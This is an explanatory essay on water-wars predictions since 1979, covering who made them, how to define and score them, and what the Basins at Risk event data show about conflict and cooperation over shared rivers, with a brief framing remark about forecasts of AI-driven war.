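# The water-wars predictions: how they fared, why they ran too high, and what they imply for forecasts of AI-driven conflict

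## The argument that water shortage leads to war, and how to score it

The water-wars prediction is that shortages of fresh water will cause wars between countries. Statesmen, officials, scholars and journalists have made it since the late 1970s, most often about the Middle East. Conflict researchers generally agree that states have fought no modern war over water, although disputes over rivers have caused bloodshed, and violence involving water has risen within countries and in wars that began for other reasons. Some forecasters now argue similarly that artificial intelligence (AI) will drive states to war. The water predictions can help readers judge these forecasts because they can be compared with more than four decades of outcomes.

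The worry starts from the fact that many countries share rivers. *Basins At Risk* (Yoffe, 2001) defines a shared basin as all the land, across two or more countries, that drains through a river and its tributaries into the ocean or an inland lake or sea. *Reviewing Water Wars and Water Weaponisation Literatures* (2025), a survey from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, puts the number of rivers that cross borders at 310. About 52% of the world's people live in their basins.

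### The premises

One of the fairer statements of the argument comes from an opponent of it, the geographer Aaron Wolf of Oregon State University. Stripped down, the case that Wolf (1998), in *Conflict and cooperation along international waterways*, sets out before attacking it has four premises:

1. Demand for fresh water will outrun supply.
2. Water has no substitute.
3. Rivers cross borders, so one country's use can be another's loss.
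4. States will fight for what they cannot do without.

The claim about demand usually rests on food. Pryor (2007), in *Water Stress And Water Wars*, traces the reasoning: growing populations need more food, new farmland is running out, and fertiliser and better seed bring ever smaller gains. That leaves irrigation as the way to grow more, just as new dams are becoming very expensive. Farming already accounts for about 70% of the water people use.

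Pryor, an economist who doubts the conclusion, distinguishes water stress from scarcity, both of which get called "shortage". A country is water-stressed if it has less water than some norm, such as 1,000 cubic metres per person per year. It has a scarcity if people want more water at the current price than they can get. The norm is only a convention, and a government can sometimes end a scarcity by raising the price. Pryor projected that the share of humanity living in water-stressed countries would rise from about a tenth in 2000 to about a third by 2025, but most of the increase came from India falling below the norm. The argument that shortage leads to war requires a shortage that would persist despite the obvious countermeasures, such as higher prices, drip irrigation, and canals from wet regions to dry ones. Pryor notes that forecasts seldom allow for these.

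Drinking water has no substitute, but the argument holds only if irrigation water has none either, because irrigation water is most of what a dry country is short of. The country must therefore be unable to buy its grain abroad, which would in effect import the water used to grow it (researchers call this virtual water). It must also be unable to desalinate seawater at a price it can afford.

Rivers plainly cross borders, but the premise also requires that upstream use cut the downstream flow enough to hurt, and that the two states have no good way of settling the dispute. In the 1990s the pessimists had a case that international law settled such disputes badly. Wolf describes a United Nations convention on shared rivers that took 27 years to draft and contained two principles in tension, "equitable use", which upstream states cite, and the duty not to cause appreciable harm, which downstream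 states cite. The International Court of Justice can hear a river case only if the parties consent, and by 1998 it had decided only one, about a dam on the Danube. For the argument to hold, treaties and joint river commissions must also fail to settle these disputes.

*Reviewing Water Wars and Water Weaponisation Literatures* traces the argument's step from need to war to a zero-sum view of relations between states, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But even for a desperate state, war has to look better than a bargain and has to deliver water. Wolf points out that few states could expect that. An upstream state has no reason to attack, since the water reaches it first. A weak downstream state would be foolhardy to try. A strong downstream state could bomb a dam, but the flood would hit its own territory.

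All four premises must hold in the same basin at the same time. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), much lower than people tend to expect from a chain of plausible steps. But the chance of a war somewhere rises with the number of basins. If 20 rivers each had an independent 1% chance of war per decade, the chance of at least one war in the decade would be roughly 18%. These figures are invented, but they show why the chance of a water war somewhere and the chance of a war over a particular river need separate estimates.

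### Homer-Dixon's narrower version

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist who led a research project on environment and conflict at the University of Toronto, tried to identify which rivers deserve worry. He reported little empirical support for the idea that shortages of renewable resources cause wars between states (Homer-Dixon 1994). In the same article he judged river water the renewable resource most likely to stimulate such a war, which ranked it first among unlikely causes. People often cite that judgement, as Wolf does, to count him among those who predicted water wars.

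He argued that a river war requires a downstream country that depends heavily on the river and is strong compared with its upstream neighbour. Downstream states often fear that the neighbour will use water to coerce them, and he thought this fear most dangerous in a state that believes it has the military power to put things right. In a Globe and Mail article the following year, *The Myth of Global Water Wars*, he added that the upstream country must be able to restrict the flow and that the two countries must have a history of antagonism. He called the downstream country's military superiority the most important condition.

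Very few river basins meet all these conditions. Homer-Dixon's clearest case was the Nile, where Egypt depended wholly on the river, had turbulent relations with Sudan and Ethiopia, and was vastly more powerful than either. Egypt had threatened war several times. On the Ganges, India's Farakka Barrage, a huge dam near the border, seriously damaged farmland and fisheries in Bangladesh, but Bangladesh was too weak to do more than plead. He dismissed talk of war on the Mekong, the Indus and the Euphrates for the same reason.

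His other example is South Africa, which was short of water and spent thirty years negotiating unsuccessfully with Lesotho to divert water from Lesotho's mountains. In 1986 South Africa backed a successful military coup there, and within months the two governments agreed to build the scheme. South Africa said it acted because Lesotho sheltered African National Congress guerrillas. Homer-Dixon accepted this as a key motive but suspected that water was another. If he was right, a state that met his main conditions got its water by backing a coup, without going to war. A river war is possible in a basin that meets all his conditions, but the conditions do not make one probable, and the basin may never have one.

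### What counts as a water war

For judging the prediction, a water war is a war between states in which control of fresh water is a main cause. Wolf's count leaves out fighting inside a country, wars in which armies use water as a weapon or wreck waterworks, and quarrels about fishing, ports, shipping or a border that follows a river. These exclusions affect the count. One published list of eighteen water disputes contained only one armed conflict, on the Cenepa river in South America, and Wolf found that it was about where the border ran.

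Most researchers define war by a numerical threshold that others have set. J. David Singer and Melvin Small, who founded the Correlates of War Project to catalogue wars since 1816, required sustained combat between organised armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. They counted only the deaths of military personnel, as Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*. The project later specified that the 1,000 deaths must occur within a twelve-month period. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden also sets the threshold for war at 1,000 battle-related deaths, but within a calendar year. Its lower category, armed conflict, starts at 25 deaths.

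A militarised dispute is much smaller than a war and need not involve any deaths. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* defines it as one state threatening, displaying or using force short of war against another state's government, forces, property or territory. A finding that river neighbours have more militarised disputes than other countries therefore does not show that they have more wars.

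The fighting between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in April 2021 shows how much depends on these choices. Some Tajiks began installing surveillance cameras at a station that divides the water of the Isfara River, on land that both countries claim. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the quarrel between civilians drew in security forces from both sides. The fighting escalated from fists and stones to mortars and rockets. *Conflicts over water and water infrastructure at the Tajik-Kyrgyz border* (Arynova and Schmeier) reports that 55 people died, most of them civilians.

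The fighting fell far short of the 1,000-death standard for a war, but it easily fits the definition of a militarised dispute. UCDP's *Kyrgyzstan – Tajikistan* entry classes it as an armed conflict between two states and attributes it mainly to disagreement over control of the water facility. RULAC's *International armed conflicts between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan*, a legal classification, also treats it as an armed conflict. A newspaper reader who learned that two countries' troops had shelled each other around a waterworks would probably call it a water war.

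Even if the threshold were lowered to 25 deaths, a scorer would still have to decide whether the clash supports the scarcity argument. Water triggered the fighting, but Arynova and Schmeier think the clash fits the argument badly. Records from 1911 to 2012 showed no significant decline in the Isfara's flow, and the two countries have the most water per person in Central Asia. Arynova and Schmeier blame bad management, infrastructure that loses up to half the water, and a border that the two governments had never finished drawing.

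The verdict can depend on whether a war must be formally declared, as well as on how many people died. A writer for New Security Beat, a blog on environment and security, pointed out that a widely used scale of water events reserves its most hostile grade for a formal declaration of war. Israel's bombing of Jordan's East Ghor Canal in 1969 is therefore graded one level lower. States now rarely declare war, so very few conflicts would receive the top grade.

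### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored if people who disagree about it now could later agree on whether it came true. It needs a clearly defined event, a place, a deadline and a probability.

"The next war will be over water" names an event, though neither "war" nor "over" has a settled meaning, and it names no place. People who repeat it usually seem to mean something closer to "some day" than to a literal "next", under which the first war about anything else would refute the sentence. The Association for Asian Studies' *The Mundane Violence of International Water Conflicts* objects to this habit of placing water wars "at some unspecified point in the future". The variant about the wars of the twenty-first century does have an end date, but nobody can give it a final score until 2100. "Will" literally means a probability of 100%, which few of the speakers would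 have bet on. Cautious writers go to the other extreme. The United States Institute of Peace warns that water shortfalls "could engender or exacerbate" conflicts, which is sensible but compatible with any outcome.

After Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan fought again in September 2022, a private intelligence firm made a forecast that was easier to score. Grey Dynamics' *Kyrgyzstan-Tajikistan Border Clashes* judged it "likely" that violent skirmishes would break out between the two countries within six months. The forecast has a place, a deadline and an event that a reader could more or less recognise. UCDP describes the ceasefire that ended the September fighting as largely upheld, which counts against the forecast, but a single exchange of fire might be enough to make it correct, because "violent skirmishes" has no minimum size. "Likely" is also vague, since it could mean 55% or 85%.

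If the forecaster replaces the word with a number, we can score the forecast. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to a war that never came scores 0.81, and one who gave 10% scores 0.01. Because unlikely things do happen, it takes a run of forecasts to tell good judgement from luck.

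To choose the number, a forecaster can start from a base rate, meaning how often this kind of event has happened in comparable cases. Wolf reports that a colleague searched a catalogue of 412 international crises between 1918 and 1994 and found four in which water was at least partly a cause, a base rate of about 1%.

Most of the argument is over which comparable cases to use, known as the reference class. Wolf's 1% is the share of crises that involved water, not the chance that a dispute over a river will become a war. Estimating that chance would require a list of river disputes, including those that never became crises. The period also matters. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946, so a rate drawn from calmer decades may now be too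 low. People who predict water wars object more fundamentally that demand for water is reaching unprecedented levels, which would leave no proper reference class. Wolf writes that it would be disingenuous to argue about the future from history alone, and gives other reasons to doubt the prediction.

Some predictions are conditional warnings that something bad will happen unless people act to prevent it. Suppose an official says that two countries will fight over a river unless they agree on how to share it. If they sign a treaty and stay at peace, the warning is neither confirmed nor refuted, because nobody knows what would have happened without the treaty. The warning may even have helped keep the peace. Peace without an agreement would clearly count against the warning. Scoring it therefore requires deciding beforehand what would qualify as an agreement. Otherwise, someone could later credit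 any meeting of water ministers with preventing the war.

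## The predictions on record since 1979

Lists of water-war predictions usually begin with Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt. In the spring of 1979, days after signing the peace treaty with Israel, he declared that "the only matter that could take Egypt to war again is water". This account comes from *Nations Must Join Together for Water-Conservation And Sharing Projects to Promote World Peace*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in May 1992. Many lists omit that Sadat was warning Ethiopia, which controls the headwaters of the Nile.

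Sadat had said something similar in 1978: that Egypt depended completely on the Nile and would never hesitate to fight anyone who tried to take it away, "because it is a matter of life or death". The quotation appears in CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a summary of a 1991 article by the water researcher Peter Gleick.

Both statements were closer to threats than to forecasts, since Sadat would have decided whether Egypt fought. In 1980 he and Ethiopia's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, did threaten war after Sadat promised Israel that he would divert Nile water to irrigate desert land and Mengistu objected. Sudan's president calmed the quarrel, according to *Threat of war over Nile recedes*, a newspaper report from that August in Papers Past. Egypt's next war, in 1991, had nothing to do with water. It sent troops to help drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

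In May 1990, King Hussein of Jordan gave Israel a warning much like Sadat's, as The Christian Science Monitor also reported. The two countries signed a peace treaty four years later.

### A quotation with three dates

Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Egypt's minister of state for foreign affairs in the 1980s and Secretary-General of the United Nations from 1992, is usually quoted as predicting that the region would next go to war over "the waters of the Nile, not politics". Sources disagree about when he said it. Grist's *Water and the war on terror* (2010), Giulio Boccaletti's *The Water Wars Myth* (2022) and the Wilson Center's *Asia's Water Problems Could Provoke Major Conflict* give 1985, and the last of these places it in a speech. World's Water's *Egypt threatens Ethiopia over Nile plans* and Patricia Kameri-Mbote's *Water, Conflict, and Cooperation* give 1988. Other accounts give 1991.

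The latest date is probably wrong. An intern in Washington was already hearing in the spring of 1989 that the next Middle Eastern war would be over water, according to CFR's *Is War About to Break Out in the Horn of Africa?* (2018). *The politics of water* notes that Boutros-Ghali also spoke to the US Congress in 1989 about the importance of water. The 1985 date may come from an interview he gave that year, but in the part The Christian Science Monitor describes, he predicted a flight of refugees to Europe, not a war. These accounts contradict one another and offer nothing more precise than "a 1985 speech", so they cannot settle whether 1985 or 1988 is correct.

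The wording has changed too. Eckart Woertz, in *Myths About Food Security and Water*, quotes Boutros-Ghali as saying "not oil" where others have "not politics". Africa Sustainability Matters' *Climate Change and Growing Population Exerting Pressure* describes him as head of the United Nations in 1985, seven years before he took office, and adds that people have since turned a later remark of his into a prediction of a Third World War. Capacity4dev's *Is the water war coming?*, on a European Union discussion site, includes a list of famous quotations that attributes to him a 1988 warning that competition for water could provoke wars in Africa and the Middle East. That sentence is a BBC journalist's paraphrase from February 2005, which appears in Resilience's *Ex-UN chief warns of water wars* (2005).

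The original prediction failed, whatever its date. CFR counts thirteen wars in the region between 1989 and early 2018, and Woertz finds that none of the wars since the prediction was fought over water.

Boutros-Ghali made a better forecast in the 2005 interview, because it can be checked. He said that military confrontation between the Nile countries was almost inevitable unless they shared the water equitably. They have not gone to war over it, even though they still lack the agreement he called for. Egypt and Ethiopia have since negotiated for more than a decade over Ethiopia's huge new dam without settling the dispute. The dam is now complete and nearly full, and CSIS's *Guardians of the Nile* still rates a war over it unlikely.

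### Scholars in the early 1990s

The policy analyst Joyce Starr published *Water Wars* in *Foreign Policy* in 1991, during the Gulf War. The title refers to wars, but the prediction in the abstract is only that "the water crisis could erupt" when the fighting in the Gulf ends. A crisis could mean dry taps or failed harvests rather than war. Starr's main complaint was that Western leaders were not treating Middle Eastern water as a strategic priority.

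Asit Biswas, a specialist in water policy, made a rarer kind of prediction that year, one with a deadline. He wrote that tensions between certain neighbours over shared rivers, lakes and aquifers "may escalate to the point of war" before the twenty-first century began. The source for this quotation is a speech by Kader Asmal, a South African minister who chaired the World Commission on Dams, as reported in Environment News Service's *Water Wars Not a Worry* (2000). No such war occurred, and by 2006 Biswas had changed his mind. When a reporter in Stockholm asked him about water wars, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said they would not happen for at least a hundred years (Deen, *"Water Wars" a Myth, Say Experts*, 2006).

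Gleick, who co-founded the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California, made a different claim that people often count as a water-wars prediction. In *Water and Conflict*, Gleick (1993) argued that water and water systems were "increasingly likely to be both objectives of military action and instruments of war". An army can bomb a pumping station or flood a valley in a war that began over something else. This has happened repeatedly. Boccaletti describes Russian forces cutting off Mariupol's water in 2022, and both sides breaching dams to flood the battlefield. Gleick's forecast has therefore done much better than the others, but it gives little support to the idea that scarcity starts wars between states. In a later article, *Water, Conflict, and Peace*, Gleick wrote that diplomacy and international norms restrain violence between nations more than violence within them.

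### Serageldin and the missing "unless"

The best-known prediction came from Ismail Serageldin, an Egyptian who was a vice-president of the World Bank. "Many of the wars this century were about oil," he warned, "but wars of the next century will be over water." On Sunday 6 August 1995, the day the World Bank released a report on water, Connor (1995) quoted him in the British newspaper The Independent, in *Water shortages 'to be new cause of wars'*. Boccaletti places the prediction in a speech to water experts in Stockholm that year, but that meeting opened a week after the article appeared.

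Homer-Dixon, replying in the Globe and Mail later that year, said the remark came from a press release, which fits the date. The published version of the Stockholm address (Serageldin 1995, in *Strategic Water Resources Management*) contains no prediction of war. However, it mentions events of 1996, so it is not an exact record of what Serageldin said in Stockholm.

In Serageldin's own later account of the warning, the wars will come "unless we change our approach to managing" water. That condition makes the warning a plea for better management rather than a prophecy, but most people have left it out when repeating the warning. Asmal omitted it in 2000, as did Moloney in *What Water Wars?* (2014) and The Wilson Quarterly in *Beyond Water Wars* (2019).

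Connor's report, from the day the World Bank published its study, does not include the condition either, which is a reason to doubt that careless journalists cut it. An Associated Press story the next day, in Roanoke Times' *Water, Water Might Not Be Everywhere* (1995), does quote Serageldin saying "unless", but he was warning that the world would have "a worsening water crisis" unless current trends changed. The closest match from that year is in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, which reported a World Bank warning, presented at a seminar in Italy, that scarcity would lead to military conflicts if politicians did not act soon.

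So the World Bank was attaching conditions to its warnings in 1995, and Serageldin may well have meant his to be conditional. Either the first reporters shortened his sentence or he later combined two of his remarks. People who now quote him without the clause are quoting him as The Independent first did. Including the clause would not make the prediction easier to score, because almost any reform could count as a changed approach.

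Serageldin's colleague Stephen Lintner, an environmental specialist at the World Bank, told Connor the same day that there was high potential for military conflict in the basins of the Jordan, the Tigris and the Euphrates. Few people quote Lintner's prediction, though it was more specific than Serageldin's.

Serageldin defended himself in 2009, after the writer Wendy Barnaby argued in *Nature* that nations do not go to war over water. In his letter of reply, which the blogger psd (2009) excerpted in *Debate on water wars in Nature*, he conceded that those who thought international water wars unlikely were "probably right". He now worried more about fighting inside countries, where drought pushes one group onto another's land, but he still thought a state might go to war if a much weaker upstream neighbour blocked its river. This is nearly what Homer-Dixon had told him in 1995, so by 2009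 the two men disagreed mostly about emphasis. Serageldin's remaining objection was to dismissing the whole issue as a myth.

### Warnings since 2000

On 1 March 2001, Kofi Annan, Boutros-Ghali's successor at the United Nations, told the Association of American Geographers that fierce competition for fresh water "may well become a source of conflict and wars ..." (United Nations, *Secretary-General Asks United States Geographers to Work With Him*, 2001). Dabelko and Wolf's policy brief on the United Nations, *Water, Conflict, and Cooperation*, puts this beside his remark the following year that water problems "can also be a catalyst for cooperation", a phrase that also appears in the United Nations text of his message for World Water Day in 2002. In 2003 he went further, observing in another United Nations text that people often say water shortages will at some point lead to armed conflict,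 "but this need not be the ...".

Annan's change of tone is therefore well documented. He did not retract his earlier statement and, strictly speaking, did not need to, because "may well" and "need not" are compatible.

The same month as Annan's speech, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers said that wars over water might come "in the next few years", above all in the Near and Middle East. Agence France Presse reported the forecast in *Water, the Looming Source of World Conflict* (2001). More than twenty-five years later, its rough deadline has certainly passed.

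Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, told the World Economic Forum in 2008 that lack of water might lead to conflict, especially in poor nations. "Many more conflicts lie just over the horizon," he added, according to *Decoupling Water and Violent Conflict* in Issues in Science and Technology. He did not say whether he meant wars between countries, civil wars or riots.

Ban also called water scarcity "a potent fuel for wars and conflict". Common Dreams' *Blue Gold* (2009) presents this as his response to a report from the British charity International Alert, which identified 46 countries where water and climate stresses could ignite violent conflict by 2025. Naming countries and a date makes the forecast easier to test, but "could ignite" is consistent with any outcome, and several of the countries would probably have seen violence anyway. A fair test would compare how often violence broke out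 in those 46 countries and in similar countries left off the list.

Newer warnings tend to name rivers. In 2024, Francis Galgano, a geographer at Villanova University, identified nine basins where conflict was under way or the potential for armed conflict was high, including the Nile, the Tigris-Euphrates and the Helmand. He set no deadline, and said "I really hope that I'm wrong" in CNBC's *Water shortages are likely brewing future wars*.

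The same article includes a forecast from the consultancy Control Risks that is easier to check because it covers a measurable quantity over a short period. Control Risks counted water-related security incidents, including protests, and found that the monthly average had more than tripled between early 2019 and May 2024. It judged a slowdown "very unlikely" in the coming months. The forecast concerns unrest rather than war between states.

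### Forecasts that war was unlikely

Homer-Dixon replied to Serageldin in the Globe and Mail that claims that the next century's wars would be over water were "almost certainly wrong". Besides the four conditions for a river war described earlier, he gave two reasons to expect few wars over renewable resources in general. A conqueror can quickly turn captured oil or iron into military strength, but not forests or cropland. Countries that live off renewable resources also tend to be poor, so they can seldom afford an army able to seize a neighbour's resources. He accepted that both arguments apply only partly to river water, because rich countries and their armies need it too.

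Asmal told the Stockholm water conference in 2000 that there was "not a shred of evidence" for the rhetoric of water wars, though he allowed that it had some value in alerting people to scarcity. In 2006, Pryor expected armed conflicts between states over water not to intensify in the coming decades.

US intelligence agencies made the most useful forecast of this kind in 2012. In a joint assessment, they warned that over the next ten years, water problems in many countries important to the United States would risk instability and state failure and raise regional tensions. But they judged war between states over water unlikely in that period. Issues in Science and Technology reports both judgements.

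Two episodes in the ten years to 2022 could count against the assessment. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and some people called it a war for water, because Ukraine had been withholding water from Crimea since 2014. Boccaletti, writing four months into the war, rejected this and pointed to economics, identity, history and security. He was arguing a case, but the course of the invasion supports him, because Russia would have had little reason to march on Kyiv if it had mainly wanted a canal in the south. The other episode, the April 2021 clash between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, was far too small to count as a war.

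The agencies were right on the definition of a water war used here. Someone who counts any deadly clash between two armies over a waterworks would count the 2021 clash against them. If "unlikely" meant a 20% chance, their Brier score is 0.04, close to the perfect score of 0. The forecast was easy, since anyone who assumed that the future would resemble the past would have made it. Their warnings about instability are much harder to grade, because a country can be at risk of state failure for ten years and not fail.

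Judging the predictions also requires keeping to one meaning of "war". In 2013 the strategist Brahma Chellaney wrote for Project Syndicate that "political and economic water wars" were already under way, by which he meant dam-building and coercive diplomacy. Both were already happening when the predictions began, so by that standard the pessimists were right from the start.

### How the predictions score

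The table grades the main statements. The last three rows are forecasts that water wars would not happen or were unlikely.

| Forecaster | Event | Place | Deadline | Probability | Conditional? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat, 1979 | Egypt at war, over water only | Nile | None | "Could" | Implicitly, on a threat to the Nile | No Nile war; Egypt fought Iraq in 1991 |
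| Boutros-Ghali, 1985 or 1988 | Next regional war is over water | Middle East, Nile | The next war | "Will" | No | Wrong |
| Starr, 1991 | "Water crisis" | Middle East | After the Gulf War | "Could" | No | Too vague to score |
| Biswas, 1991 | Tensions reach the point of war | Unnamed neighbours | End of 2000 | "May" | No | No such war |
| Gleick, 1993 | Water as military target and weapon | None | None | "Increasingly likely" | No | Happened, in wars with other causes |
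| Serageldin, 1995 | Wars over water | None | 2100 | "Will" | In his later version | None so far |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2001 | Wars over water | Mainly Middle East | "Next few years" | "May" | No | No such war |
| Annan, 2001 | "Conflict and wars" | None | None | "May well" | No | Too vague to score |
| Boutros-Ghali, 2005 | Military confrontation | Nile | None | "Almost inevitable" | Yes, on unequal sharing | No settlement and no war |
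| Ban, 2008 | "Conflicts" | Mainly poor nations | "Just over the horizon" | Stated as fact | No | Too vague to score |
| Galgano, 2024 | Armed conflict | Nine basins | None | "High" potential | No | Open |
| Homer-Dixon, 1995 | Few or no water wars | World | 2100 | "Almost certainly" | No | Right so far |
| US agencies, 2012 | No water war between states | World | 2022 | War "unlikely" | No | Right |
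| Biswas, 2006 | No water wars | World | 2106 | Stated as fact | No | Right so far |

Events have clearly refuted only one prediction of a water war, Boutros-Ghali's "next war". Biswas in 1991 and PricewaterhouseCoopers set deadlines that have passed, but both said "may", so the absence of war is only mild evidence against them. Serageldin's sentence, taken literally, already looks doubtful, because this century's wars in Iraq, Georgia and Ukraine were mainly about other things. Most of the warnings were too loosely worded for events to prove them wrong, so it would be unfair to call them a long run of failed forecasts.

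### Why famous quotations are a poor sample

These statements are famous because they are striking, so they are a bad guide to what experts believed. All six quotations on the Capacity4dev list are warnings. Nobody assembling such a list would include a hydrologist who expected governments to keep holding talks. Arunabha Ghosh, who co-wrote a United Nations report on water, told Deen that water wars make good headlines and agreements do not.

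Specialists often said the opposite at the time. Jennie Bristow wrote in Times Higher Education that politicians were preoccupied with the prospect of a water war, but experts did not believe that shortages would start one. In 2019, Geoff Dabelko, an environmental-security researcher, complained in The Wilson Quarterly that he had been trying to rebut the same headlines for nearly thirty years.

The quotations are also less independent than they look. Sadat, Boutros-Ghali and Serageldin were all Egyptian, and Boutros-Ghali had served in Sadat's government. Homer-Dixon singled out Egypt as the most likely exception to his scepticism, so readers may have mistaken a reasonable worry about the Nile for a view about rivers everywhere. The conflicting dates and mangled wording suggest that many later writers copied from one another, and all the articles quoting Serageldin repeat a single forecast.

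The sceptical statements have the same weakness. People remember Homer-Dixon's reply because it answered a famous sentence, and Biswas's "absolute nonsense" because it is rude. Measuring expert opinion would take a different method, such as surveying specialists or coding every article on shared rivers that a fixed set of journals published in a given period. A survey from 1995 would show whether other specialists shared Serageldin's view.

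## Two databases of water events and what IWMI concluded

Before 2000, most people who wrote about water wars argued from a few disputed rivers, such as the Jordan and the Nile. These cases can't show how often shared water leads to violence, because they leave out rivers where countries only complained, negotiated or signed treaties. Researchers at Oregon State University therefore tried to list every instance of conflict or cooperation between countries over shared fresh water since 1948. Their project, Basins at Risk, produced most of the figures now quoted against the water-wars prediction, including some that people credit to the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), a research centre in Colombo, Sri Lanka. People who say that violence over water is rising fast usually rely on a different list, the Pacific Institute's Water Conflict Chronology.

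### How Oregon State counted

Basins at Risk collected event data, a dated list of incidents, each graded on a fixed scale. Yoffe explains that an incident had to take place in a shared basin, involve countries of that basin, and concern fresh water as something to consume or manage, as in flood control. Like Wolf's count, the list therefore leaves out disputes within a country and attacks on waterworks in wars about something else.

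The team searched three datasets in which political scientists had recorded how states treat one another. None had a code for water, so the team searched the short summaries for words such as "dam" and "river", then removed false matches such as "Amsterdam" and "damage". The largest dataset held 256,373 records. The search words matched 5,300 of them, and 388 of those were about shared fresh water.

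About half the events came from news archives, mainly those of a CIA service that translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers. Those archives seemed to cover Central America thinly, so the team also searched The New York Times for that region. Oregon State's treaty collection supplied another 126 events, and histories and case studies filled some gaps. At least one researcher double-checked every news article.

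To grade the events, the team adapted a 15-point scale by the political scientist Edward Azar, adding water-specific entries and a most-hostile grade for a formal declaration of war. Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano report the number of events at each grade in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*.

| Grade | Typical content | Events, 1948–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | Formal declaration of war | 0 |
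| −6 | Extensive acts of war, such as invasion or full-scale battle | 21 |
| −5 | Small military acts, such as border skirmishes or blockades | 16 |
| −4 | Breaking off relations, backing rebels | 6 |
| −3 | Sanctions, cutting a neighbour's flow, building a dam over its protests | 50 |
| −2 | Official threats and condemnations | 164 |
| −1 | Mild complaints | 250 |
| 0 | Neutral acts | 96 |
| +1 | Meetings, talks, mild support | 438 |
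| +2 | Official verbal support | 190 |
| +3 | Scientific agreements, joint working groups | 170 |
| +4 | Economic and technical agreements, joint water projects | 266 |
| +5 | Military or strategic support | 7 |
| +6 | Freshwater treaty | 157 |
| +7 | Voluntary union into one country | 0 |

Two entries show how the grading worked. In 1976 Bangladesh formally protested against India at the United Nations over the Ganges, and the team graded this −2. In June 1999 herdsmen in a village in western Mali refused to let a Mauritanian horseman use a watering hole. He came back with his clansmen and attacked the village, killing two people, and the retaliation killed eleven more. The team graded this −3, the same as economic sanctions, probably because villagers did the fighting. The scale mostly measures what governments do to each other, so a deadly clash between civilians can rank as less severe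 than a naval blockade that kills nobody.

### What the counts show

Of the 1,831 events, 67% were cooperative, 28% were hostile and the rest were neutral. Only 37 events, or 2%, reached the two grades for military force. Thirty of those 37 were between Israel and one of its neighbours, all before 1971. The rest of the world had seven in 52 years.

About half of the cooperative events were only verbal, as were 414 of the 507 hostile ones. Excluding verbal and neutral events leaves 600 cooperative acts and 93 hostile ones, which raises the cooperative share to 87%.

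The team's sources may also have favoured cooperation, because it had an archive of treaties but no equally complete record of hostile acts short of a crisis. Without the 126 events that came from the treaty archive, the cooperative share falls only to 65%. Other biases made cooperation look less common than it was. The data rest on public reports, so they miss secret cooperation such as the "picnic table talks" between Israel and Jordan about the Jordan river, and the Middle East and North Africa, the least cooperative region, supplied more events than any other. The finding that countries cooperate over water more often than they quarrel therefore looks solid.

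The trend over time is much less reliable. One of the news archives yielded about 25 usable events a year, while its online successor, which the team could search in more detail, yielded about 80. Yoffe warns that the steep rise in recorded events towards 1999 largely reflects such differences. Only 122 of the 265 basins have any recorded events, and a basin with none may have been calm or may just have had no reporters.

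The project's averages also need careful reading, because they depend on how the events were weighted. To compare basins and countries, the team converted the grades to a steeper scale, on which −1 stays at −1 but −2 becomes −6.6 and −6 becomes −130.4, with the positive grades mirroring the negative ones. On this scale one treaty cancels out one extensive act of war and outweighs nineteen official threats. Yoffe and colleagues say that they chose the weights because they considered the extremes more significant, and that other weights are possible. Giving a battle far more weight than a treaty would lower the averages for rivers such as the Jordan.

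The absence of events at −7 proves little, because an undeclared water war would be graded −6. Of the 21 events at −6, nineteen concerned the quantity of water and two concerned infrastructure. That grade covers both an invasion and a single large bombing raid, so the claim that none of the 21 was a water war depends on knowing what happened in each case.

### Seven violent disputes or 37

Some organisations say states have clashed violently over water seven times in modern history, and others say 37. Both numbers trace back to Oregon State, but to different counts.

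The seven cases come from Wolf's 1998 article. His colleague had found four water-related crises, and researchers at the University of Alabama added three more cases. Wolf was looking for cases in which states threatened or used armed force over water, and only four of the seven involved shooting. "Seven violent disputes" is therefore wrong even for his list.

The 37 are single incidents from the Basins at Risk data for 1948 to 1999. A long dispute can produce many incidents. For example, Israel and Syria exchanged fire over water between 1951 and 1953 and again between 1964 and 1966. This would be one or two entries in a list of disputes, but a list of incidents would include every reported exchange separately.

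Removing Israel's 30 incidents from the 37 also happens to leave seven, but they are not the same as Wolf's seven, which include the fighting between Israel and Syria.

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Wolf said in a talk that states had both fired shots and mobilised armies over water only seven times in modern history, and he contrasted this with 3,600 water treaties from the same period. In his article, however, those treaties date from between the years 805 and 1984, and most of them deal with navigation. The like-for-like comparison in the article is between seven incidents and 145 treaties, all from the twentieth century, which is still a large imbalance.

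### What changed after 1999

The 67% figure covers the second half of the twentieth century, so it cannot show whether Serageldin was wrong about the twenty-first. At most, it gives forecasters a base rate to adjust for growing populations, new dams and a changing climate.

A later update extended the count to 2008. Water Politics' *International cooperation over water outweighs conflict*, which reproduces a UNESCO article, gives 44 violent disputes for the sixty years from 1948, 30 of them still between Israel and a neighbour. The number of other disputes had doubled from seven to fourteen. Unless the team also added older incidents when it revised the data, the rest of the world had as many violent disputes in nine years as in the previous 52.

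Better coverage probably explains a good part of that increase. In the same update, the total for hostile events of every kind, including mere complaints, rose from 507 to 759, so the yearly rate nearly tripled. Seven incidents are also too few to establish a trend. Still, the update doesn't support the view that violence over shared rivers was dying out.

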